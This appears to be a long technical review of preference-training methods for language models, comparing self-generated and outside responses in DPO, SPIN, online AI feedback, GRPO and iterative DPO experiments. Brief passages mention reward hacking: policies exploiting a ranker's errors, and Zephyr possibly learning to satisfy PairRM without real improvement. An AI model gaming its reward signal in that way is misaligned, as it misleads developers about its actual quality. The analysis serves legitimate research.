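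In their language model experiments, Tajwar and colleagues first used response length as the reward because it is easy to measure. When shorter responses earned more reward, PPO made more progress if its samples came from a more recent version of the model. This hardly mattered when the target was the average length in the dataset, which the model already produced. Recent samples helped most when the stored comparisons consisted mainly of responses cut to short lengths, unlike anything the starting model wrote. A version of DPO that sampled its pairs from the current model beat both PPO and standard DPO on the two tasks whose targets the starting model was unlikely to produce.

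The pattern also appeared on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human preferences, for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The reward model that ranked the new samples was trained on the same stored comparisons that the offline methods used, so the benefit did not come from extra preference labels. But the starting model had also generated the stored AlpacaFarm responses, so the experiment compared new samples with old ones from the same model and did not test better answers from a stronger model.

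### Two rounds on UltraFeedback

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, did provide such an alternative. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using prompts from UltraFeedback. In each round, they took the pairs either from the dataset, whose responses came from various other models, or from the policy itself, which wrote two responses per prompt at temperature 0.7. PairRM, a pairwise ranker with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, so neither source had the advantage of a better judge.

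Of the three models, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, which Meta did. Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) had only had supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' responses | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
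| Own responses | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models' responses | Other models' responses | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models' responses | Own responses | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own responses | Other models' responses | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own responses | Own responses | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 gained about three times as much from its own responses as from the dataset in the first round, and almost nothing from a second round on the dataset. Zephyr gained more from the dataset at first, but after one round on other models' responses, its own responses added more, 12.5 points against 3.0. Starting Zephyr on its own responses left it 14 points behind after two rounds.

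Phi-2 seems to have learned little from either source. With 805 questions, a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the differences in its column could be noise.

Tajwar and colleagues found fresh sampling most useful when good responses were improbable. Zephyr's result does not contradict this, because Zephyr could learn from models that answered better than it did, whereas in AlpacaFarm the alternative to the policy's new samples was old ones.

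Part of Zephyr's early gain may also have come from learning to write fuller answers. Its average response on the benchmark grew from 824 to 1,903 characters after a round of training on the dataset, but only to 1,278 after a round on its own responses. The length correction should remove the judge's bias towards long text, but a longer answer can be more complete.

With only two samples per prompt, the design gave self-generated responses a modest chance, because larger pools produce better chosen responses and clearer contrasts.

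### Does the two-stage account predict the better source?

Sun and colleagues divide preference training into two stages. In "preference injection", the policy has not yet learned which responses the ranker ranks highly, and it benefits from diverse responses. In "preference fine-tuning", it has roughly learned this and benefits from high-quality responses. Llama 3 was in the second stage from the start, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on the dataset, and Phi-2 never reached it.

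To separate the effect of these properties from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which are off-policy for Zephyr. Like self-generated pairs, they have little contrast, and a GPT-4 judge preferred Llama 3's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 59% of the time. In the first round, training on Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own responses and 12.7 for the dataset. After a round of training on the dataset, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own.

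Contrast and quality alone therefore explain much of the pattern. But the last comparison favours Zephyr's own responses by nearly four points, even though Llama 3 still had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval at that stage. Quality is unlikely to explain that difference, so being on-policy probably helped.

The word "diversity" is misleading here, and "contrast" would be more accurate. Sun and colleagues measure it as the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, which doesn't measure how much responses vary across the dataset. UltraFeedback pairs a good response with a randomly selected worse one, usually from a different model, so Zephyr may simply have benefited from larger differences in quality.

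The two-stage account is circular on its own because it defines the stage by which data works better. Sun and colleagues make it testable by adding a measurement before training. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of the policy's two responses with each of the dataset's two, giving four comparisons. If the policy's responses win more than half of all comparisons, the developer should train on them. The check needs about 2,000 prompts and takes roughly 3% as much compute as one pass of training.

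The rule predicted the better source in 14 of 15 cases (five models with three starting points each). Always choosing the dataset would have been right in 11. Llama 3 won 62% to 69% of comparisons, and Phi-2 won 23% to 25%. Zephyr won 40% at the start and 66% after a round of training on the dataset, which matches the switch in the table. The two models that were added later, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Pythia with 6.9 billion, never won half their comparisons, so their results test the rule only for win rates below half.

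The prediction failed in only one case. After Zephyr had trained for one round on its own responses, its new responses won 58% of comparisons judged by PairRM, yet it gained 8.5 points from the dataset and 5.5 from its own responses. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons when GPT-4 was the judge. But the comparisons were supposed to detect lower quality. Zephyr had just trained on PairRM's preferences, so it may have learned to produce responses that PairRM ranks highly without improving as much according to the benchmark's judge.

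With the SLiC-HF loss instead of DPO, the test was again right in most cases, but it failed to predict a collapse. After a round of training on the dataset, Llama 3 had reached 28.9% and won 66% of comparisons. Training it on its own responses then lowered its score to 12.7%.

The test is therefore useful, but it supports a simpler rule than the theory of stages: train on the source whose responses the ranker prefers. Yuan and colleagues' RRHF results also fit this rule, since LLaMA gained little from samples that rarely beat the responses already in its lists.

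### Strong chosen responses with self-generated rejected ones

Many developers take the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from the policy. Pan and colleagues prove that training on such pairs comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses if the policy keeps generating new rejected ones.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient, in which every pair has the weight σ(z), with z the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's. When z is small, σ(z) is approximately 1/2 + z/4. The constant 1/2 pushes every chosen response up and every rejected response down equally. The downward pushes then cancel, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Only the upward pushes remain, and these are the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning. The term z/4 adds a pull towards the reference model and slightly changes the weight on the chosen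 responses. Leaving out that small change gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{y_c}\big[\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

On this account, the self-generated rejected responses do little except keep the policy near its starting point. The approximation is good early in training but poor later. Once the policy gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, z is about −2.2, and the true weight is 0.10, but the approximation gives −0.05.

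Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6% after DPO, which used the best available responses to UltraFeedback prompts as the chosen responses and fresh responses from the model itself as the rejected ones. Plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses raised the win rate to 35.8%.

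They repeated the comparison on Open Assistant 2, a much smaller dataset of conversations written by volunteers, supplemented with responses from Mistral models. The figures there were 19.0% and 18.7%. DPO also scored higher on most of the other benchmarks, usually by less than a point. The theorem describes the results well, though DPO's small advantage is fairly consistent. The two methods used different learning rates, so similar scores don't prove that the gradients were similar.

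The theorem doesn't apply when the policy generates both the chosen and the rejected responses. In that case, the first DPO step raises the policy's win rate against itself, because the ranker's preferences determine which samples become more or less likely. When the chosen responses come from a fixed outside source, that source's response is always preferred, and the policy mainly learns to imitate it. Self-play fine-tuning uses a fixed outside source in this way over several rounds.

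In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues replaced part of an existing dataset with pairs that included the policy's own response. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the policy wrote eight responses and a reward model selected the best. If that response outscored the dataset's chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it became the rejected response.

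| Share of prompts with a self-generated response | Good chosen responses | Poor chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

Changing a tenth of the pairs raised the win rate by almost five points when the dataset's chosen responses were good. The purely off-policy pairings all did worse, reaching 36.5% at best. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

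The gain was smaller when the chosen responses were poor, and it may be smaller than the table suggests. The baseline in the table, without self-generated responses, is 25.8%, but the scores reported for these chosen responses match a dataset that gave 26.7%. Using that figure would reduce the gain to about one point. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data increases the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones.

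It isn't clear which part of the change helped. The main text describes the policy's responses as rejected ones, while the published procedure also lets them be chosen ones. In either role, the best of eight samples is much stronger than most of the responses it replaced. InCo-DPO, a 2025 method that Pan and colleagues cite, is also designed to balance the higher quality of outside responses against how far they differ from what the policy writes.

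### Quality of the chosen response or size of the gap

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a policy can improve by training on two mediocre responses, as long as one is better than the other, although the results on strong chosen responses suggest that it needs good examples to imitate.

In their cleanest test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most probable next token, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family answered the same prompts. They then trained the larger model with DPO to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's, so none of the chosen responses was better than what it could already write.

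| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, own responses over the weaker model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the weaker model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small, but seven of the eight benchmarks improved. Reversing the pairs made the model worse, so it mattered which response in each pair was preferred, and not just that the model was trained with DPO.

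The DPO gradient suggests why fine-tuning on the model's own text fails while training on the comparison succeeds. If the policy samples the chosen responses itself, the upward pushes on them average to zero at the first step, for the same reason that downward pushes cancel in Pan and colleagues' theorem. Fine-tuning uses only these upward pushes, so it has no average effect at that step, but the comparison also pushes the weaker model's responses down. Geng and colleagues used the single most probable continuation instead of random samples, so the pushes don't cancel exactly, and fine-tuning can make the policy narrower. They suggest that overfitting caused the lower score.

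DPO can push a model far beyond both responses in its training pairs. In one experiment on style, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs to add more headings, not to use three. This kind of extrapolation is useful if the preferred responses are more correct, but harmful if they only have more headings.

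Pan and colleagues' own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss predicts such extrapolation. With π_c and π_r for the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that 60% of the chosen responses have some good feature, compared with 50% of the rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. With β = 1, the best policy shows the feature 60% of the time, the same rate as the chosen responses. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy shows the feature 98% of the time. Pan and colleagues, who used β = 0.1, call it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones, but their formula supports that only when β is close to 1.

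Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier in which each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true vector θ*. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, each scaled to length one. If the cosines of the preferred and weaker teachers' angles to θ* are α_c and α_r, this difference has a component of α_c − α_r along θ*. The component is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

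The teachers' errors add noise, which does harm when it lines up with the student's own errors, but this rarely happens in high dimensions. The useful signal is (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²), where α₀ is the student's cosine, so it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The teachers' errors also build up if training goes on too long.

At a larger scale, they applied the idea to the same Tülu 3 model that Pan and colleagues used. They trained it on pairs in which the chosen response came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge. The policy wrote neither response in the Qwen pairs, so the result is not evidence for self-generated text,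 but it shows that a chosen response need not come from a better model than the policy.

Geng and colleagues tested when the quality of responses and the gap between them matter. They built 21 datasets from all pairs of seven Qwen models, with GPT-4o rating each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as the policy's own, and made little difference beyond that. The policy got worse when trained on two datasets that paired the largest model (72 billion parameters) with the 32-billion and 14-billion ones. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to avoid answers better than its own.

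Pan and colleagues started with the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they used the worst responses as the rejected ones, improving the chosen responses from low quality to the best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% when they kept the best responses as the chosen ones and changed the rejected ones.

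Both findings can hold if the experiments covered different ranges. Most of Pan and colleagues' gaps may already have been so wide that widening them further would not help, and their poorer chosen responses may have been below the policy's own level, where quality still matters. Readers cannot check either explanation from the published scores, because the two teams used different scales and Pan and colleagues did not score the starting policy's responses.

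The benchmarks also differ. Pan and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers and imitating a polished style raises the score. In the same UltraFeedback runs, improving the chosen responses raised accuracy on school maths problems by only about one point. Geng and colleagues average over many tests of knowledge and reasoning, which a change of style affects less.

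The disagreement matters less than it seems for self-generated responses. A policy's own responses are by definition at its own level, and Geng and colleagues find that the quality of the chosen response stops limiting the result at about that level. Selecting the best of many samples then improves both the chosen response and its gap over the rejected one.

### Safety training

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the source of the responses made a larger difference to safety. They fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of general and safety data. They then trained each model with DPO on several datasets built from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts.

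In one dataset, the policy wrote all the responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst. Other datasets used the policy's response as the rejected one and took the chosen one from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the responses people preferred in an existing dataset. In a third group of datasets, the policy's responses were added to a pool of responses from six or eleven models, and a reward model again picked the best and worst.

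The main measure was the attack success rate on 100 requests designed to elicit harmful content. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer received a 5, the most harmful rating. Purely self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate across the model families. Mixed pools gave the next lowest, and direct pairing with another source's response gave the highest, particularly when that response came from a stronger model. With 100 requests, a rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the consistency across models is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

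The source of the responses hardly affected accuracy on general benchmarks. For each of the three models reported in the main text, average accuracies for all seven datasets, including the original one, were within two percentage points of one another. These benchmarks mostly use multiple-choice questions, on which preference training seldom changes accuracy much, so they would not reveal a difference in the quality of longer answers.

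Wang and colleagues explain the safety result by how easy it is to tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response and applies a threshold, separated GPT-4o's responses from the policy's by a wide margin, but self-generated pairs were harder to separate. During DPO, the loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, while the loss on self-generated pairs fell slowly.

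Pairs that are easy to tell apart can interfere with learning, because DPO gives hardly any weight to pairs that the policy already separates. If every chosen response has GPT-4o's phrasing and every rejected one has the policy's, the policy can separate them by raising the probability of GPT-4o's phrasing. The pairs then lose their weight before the policy has learned much about the difference between safe and unsafe content. When both responses come from the policy, it is less able to separate them by phrasing.

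Bad labels are another possible explanation. In the direct pairings, no ranker compared the two responses, so the policy's response counted as rejected even if it was a good refusal. DPO then trained the policy to avoid some of its own safe behaviour. The mixed pools had a ranker and did better than direct pairing, but still worse than self-generated pairs. Bad labels therefore can't fully explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

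In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, by contrast, self-generated pairs made the chat models less safe. However, both responses were refusals in most of those pairs. Wang and colleagues selected the extremes of several samples, which should more often pair a safe answer with an unsafe one. If that explains the different results, the policy's own responses help safety only when they differ in safety. Getting such pairs from a model that nearly always refuses will take many samples or some filtering.

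### Preference training in other languages

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used self-generated pairs for languages with little preference data. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had two multilingual models, EuroLLM (9 billion parameters) and Aya (3 billion), write 64 responses to each prompt in each language. A reward model trained on English preferences scored the responses. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean.

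A reward model trained on English may score responses systematically higher in some languages than in others. This does no harm when both responses in a pair are in the same language, as long as the reward model ranks them correctly.

On tests in seven languages, including English, DPO on all the languages together changed EuroLLM's average score by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the language, and raised it in five. Fine-tuning on the translated dataset, whose answers EuroLLM had not written, lowered the average in every language, by 3.8 to 9.9 points. Fine-tuning on the best of its own 64 responses changed the average by between −2.7 and +5.0 points. With the same loss, training on EuroLLM's own responses therefore did less damage than training on translated ones, and DPO's effects varied less across languages. DPO changed Aya's averages by at most 0.6 points.

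Differences were clearer in open-ended answers. One judge model preferred the DPO-trained versions of EuroLLM and Aya to the originals in all seven languages, with length-controlled win rates of 54% to 58% for EuroLLM and 56% to 66% for Aya. A second judge also preferred the trained EuroLLM in every language, but gave the trained Aya win rates below 50% in Danish and English.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the self-generated responses with responses from other models and found a smaller benefit. Their two models, like Llama 3 in Sun and colleagues' experiment, had already been trained extensively after the initial stage, so the result fits the rule that capable models gain more from their own responses.

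### What decides which source works better

The best source depends mainly on whether the policy already writes responses as good as those available from other models or people. Other models' responses help most while they are clearly better than the policy's, as they were for Zephyr at first. As the policy catches up, they lose that advantage, and the policy's own responses have the benefit of reflecting the mistakes it currently makes. This favours starting with outside responses and switching to the policy's own later, which took Zephyr to 33.3%. That order isn't always best, since Llama 3 did better on its own responses from the beginning.

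The ranker used for this comparison should not be the one the policy has just been trained on. Zephyr scored 58% when PairRM was the judge and 46% when GPT-4 was, and the two results led to opposite recommendations.

A good source of responses also has to produce pairs that differ in what the developer wants to teach. Two responses from the model being trained are often too similar for that. Responses from different models usually differ more, but partly in style, and the trained model can end up learning only the style. Sampling many responses from the model being trained makes it easier to find a useful pair without introducing style differences between models, as long as the model sometimes gets the answer right.

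None of these experiments varied the strength of the policy, the source of the responses and the contrast within pairs independently, and none trained a policy larger than 9 billion parameters. Developers of small models can nearly always use responses from a stronger model. The developer of a leading model has few stronger models to use, so its practical alternatives are responses from human experts, responses from pairs of weaker models that differ in quality, and the model's own samples.

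## Repeating the process in rounds, and comparing it with reinforcement learning

A policy's samples start to go out of date as soon as it trains on them. One remedy is to repeat the process by sampling from the updated policy, ranking the new responses and training again. Reinforcement learning does this at every step. A few rounds of DPO take less compute and are easier to run than reinforcement learning, so it is useful to know how much of the benefit they provide.

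### The loop and its reference model

In each round, the developer trains the current policy π_t on the outside ranker's rankings to produce π_{t+1}. The developer must also choose the reference model for the new round.

If the original reference model stays in place, every round aims at the same best policy, and fresh samples only help the policy to approach it. If the latest policy becomes the reference model, the target moves further away each time. Suppose that the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum. After T rounds the policy is then

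$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference model is reset to the latest policy after each round, three rounds at β = 0.1 allow as much drift from the starting model as one round at β = 0.033. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, but resetting still weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the starting model.

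Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, reset the reference model after every round. They associate keeping it fixed with reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the ranker's mistakes. The formula suggests that resetting increases this risk, because it lets the policy drift further, making it more likely to reach responses on which the ranker is unreliable. Their experiments compared resetting once per pass through the data with resetting whenever the policy had drifted past a threshold. The results differed by less than 0.25 points on every test, but neither version kept the reference model fixed, so they don't show whether resetting makes reward hacking more or less likely.

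The policy's responses become outdated within a round. With 50,000 pairs in batches of 128, the policy has been updated about 390 times by the time it reaches the last batch, but its responses in that batch were written before any of those updates. The ranker can also become outdated over several rounds, because it learned to judge older responses.

Methods differ in how often they sample new responses. Standard DPO on self-generated pairs samples once, before training. Iterative DPO samples again in each round, for perhaps three to six rounds. The continuous version of RRHF sampled from a copy of the model that was updated every 32 steps. Fully online methods sample new responses for every update to the model.

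### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that works without a ranker. The chosen response always comes from the supervised fine-tuning dataset and the rejected one from the latest policy, regardless of their quality. The loss is the DPO loss, with the latest policy as the reference model and a constant λ in place of β. After each round, the new policy generates the next set of rejected responses.

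Learning stops when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's, because nothing then distinguishes chosen from rejected. With p_data for the dataset's distribution, the exact minimum of the loss in each round is

$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{\pi_{t+1}}{p_{\text{data}}} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_t}{p_{\text{data}}}\right)^{1-1/\lambda}$$

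Dividing by p_data gives the second form, which shows how the mismatch changes each round. With λ = 1, the mismatch disappears in one round. With λ = 2, each round takes the square root of the mismatch, so the policy approaches the dataset gradually. With λ below 0.5, the exponent is less than −1, and each round overshoots by more than the last. A policy that matches the dataset perfectly therefore stops changing, but even exact training doesn't always reach that match. Chen and colleagues advise raising λ as the policy gets close, which fits this calculation.

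The SPIN paper tested its method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been trained on UltraChat, the dataset SPIN also used. The paper calls the target responses human, but OpenAI's chat models generated the UltraChat dialogues, so the experiment tests imitation of a stronger model.

SPIN raised the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. DPO on 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had rated gave about the same result as SPIN's first round, and SPIN was ahead after the second. Training for longer within the first round never matched the second. But the second round used 100,000 pairs, half of them left over from the first, so its data was both larger in quantity and fresher.

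Two more passes of supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point. Pan and colleagues' theorem, which puts this kind of training close to supervised fine-tuning, holds only early in training and for fresh rejected responses. SPIN made two passes over stored ones, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the theorem. A λ below 1 also sets a target beyond the dataset, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do.

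SPIN can't reward a response for being better than the dataset's, so the dataset limits how good the policy can become. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Exceeding it requires a ranker that can prefer the policy's response to the dataset's.

### A judge at every step

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) puts such a ranker inside the training loop. For each prompt, the current policy writes two responses, a large language model picks the better one, and the policy immediately trains on that pair. The method doesn't require training a reward model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss as the ordinary DPO loss averaged over pairs from the current policy, and notes that the IPO and SLiC losses work in its place. Developers can also change what the policy learns by rewriting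 the judge's instructions, without collecting new labels.

When a judge only picks the better response, its choice doesn't show whether it saw a slight difference or a large one. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead ask the judge for scores and use them to weight supervised fine-tuning on the policy's samples. They report that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than AI preferences did. Their method also beat online AI feedback and online reinforcement learning when GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers.

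A strong judge makes it hard to tell where an improvement comes from. Many recipes first fine-tune a policy on one model's answers and then use a stronger model as the judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) attributes nearly all the gain from the second step to this difference in strength. A fair test of online feedback should therefore compare against a policy fine-tuned on the judge's answers.

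### Training on win rates

Bradley–Terry gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores fits those preferences, but each response still has a win rate against the policy's current mixture of responses. If the policy produces A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, the win rates are 52%, 44% and 54%. C has the highest win rate because it usually beats A, the most common response.

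Direct Nash Optimization, from Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), trains on these win rates. With w(y) for the win rate of y against the latest policy, the target for a pair is q = σ(w(y₁) − w(y₂)), and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, as in DPO, with the latest policy as the reference model. The loss is lowest when Δ equals the difference in win rates, which is at most 1. With fixed labels, the DPO loss instead keeps falling as Δ grows.

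The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, the equilibrium is to write A, B and C equally often. Repeated updates can circle around this mixture without settling on it, because each response wins less often as the response that beats it becomes more common.

Estimating w(y) requires comparing each response with several opponents, which is expensive. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) note in *WPO* that developers more often use iterative DPO. *WPO* adopts another part of Rosset and colleagues' approach by mixing the policy's samples with responses from a stronger model.

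### Online and offline training from the same labels

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh sampling. They used four datasets of paired responses, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. They relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they used as a substitute for human judgement.

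The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs and then ranked two fresh samples per prompt at every step. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used IPO, a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios. PPO was unsuitable because it requires fresh samples and so has no natural offline version.

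At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had the higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The online version used more compute, for sampling and for the extra model. But the offline results pooled several hyperparameter settings, while the online runs used only one. The online policy also had no additional information about preferences, since its ranker was trained on the same labels.

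Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations. They saved every pair from the online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot conversations. The pairs were useful mainly while the policy was still writing responses like those in them. Performance fell only when the shuffling was extensive, which is encouraging for training in rounds because it roughly preserves the order.

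Better stored responses did not close the gap either. When the finished online policy wrote both responses in every pair, an offline policy starting from the original model improved only slightly. It improved more when at least one response in each pair came from the original model.

When used as a classifier, the offline policy picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of stored pairs. The online policy stayed below 50% but wrote better responses. Low loss on stored pairs is therefore poor evidence that a policy writes well.

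The team also compared online and offline versions of fine-tuning on the better of two responses, which is best-of-n with n = 2 and doesn't push the worse response down. Online sampling still did better on most datasets, but this time an offline policy trained on the shuffled online pairs matched the online one. That suggests the order of the pairs matters most for losses that push rejected responses down, which fits the finding that pushing down improbable text does the most damage.

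The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. All the models belonged to the T5 family, which was already old in 2024, and another model simulated the human judgements. The experiments are stronger evidence about why online training helps than about how much it helps a current model.

### How GRPO resembles online DPO

PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces responses that beat the prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the prediction with the average of a group. The policy writes G responses to one prompt, and response i with reward r_i gets the advantage

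$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and earns a reward of 1, it gets an advantage of 1.73, and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

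With two responses, the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap. The advantages are then always +1 and −1, however small the gap. Leaving aside length normalisation and penalties, the gradient of the loss is proportional to

$$-\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

With two responses per prompt, GRPO's update has the same direction as the first DPO step on a fresh pair. Neither method learns from a tie. If training continues on the same pair, DPO gives it less weight as the policy learns to favor the higher-ranked response, while GRPO limits how far repeated updates can move the probabilities. GRPO uses every response in a larger group, whereas DPO trained on the best and worst of eight ignores the other six.

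### Six rounds of DPO on maths problems

The similarity raises the question of whether iterative DPO can match reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning has been most successful. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 maths model for six rounds on 8,000 problems. In each round the model sampled several solutions, and an automatic check of their final answers labelled the correct ones as chosen responses and the incorrect ones as rejected. Progress nearly stopped after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then to 1.2 to get more varied solutions.

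The table compares the resulting model, DPO-VP, with two models that other teams trained by reinforcement learning. All three started from the same model and were trained with 8,000 problems. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt.

| | Starting model | SimpleRL-Zero | PURE-VR | DPO-VP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | – | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Six rounds of DPO |
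| MATH-500 | 64.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Minerva Math | 15.4 | 33.5 | 36.8 | 35.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.6 | 37.6 | 41.9 | 36.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Average | 32.0 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 48.2 |
| Processors | – | 32 H100 | 8 A100 | 4 A800 |
| Time | – | 1.5 days | 1 day | Under 1 day |

Tu and colleagues conclude that DPO matched reinforcement learning. The averages support this, but they give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. AIME has only 30 problems and AMC 40, so a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.7 points. PURE-VR beat DPO-VP by 1.5 to 5 points on each of the three larger tests. DPO clearly produced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning did, but probably not all of it.

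The saving in compute is more convincing. DPO-VP used fewer than 100 processor-hours, compared with about 190 for PURE-VR and 1,150 for SimpleRL-Zero, which also ran on faster chips. Some of the difference may come from how efficiently each team's software used its hardware.

The method depends on a capable starting model. In a separate experiment, one round of DPO raised the average over four maths tests from 56.7% to 64.0% for the general Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 25.4% to 26.5% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Three rounds brought the Qwen model to 65.8%. In each of those rounds, the researchers retrained the reward model on the policy's latest solutions, labelled by DeepSeek-V3, to keep the reward model up to date. They still expect DPO to stop improving sooner than reinforcement learning in long training runs, because DPO explores less.

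### Research agents trained offline

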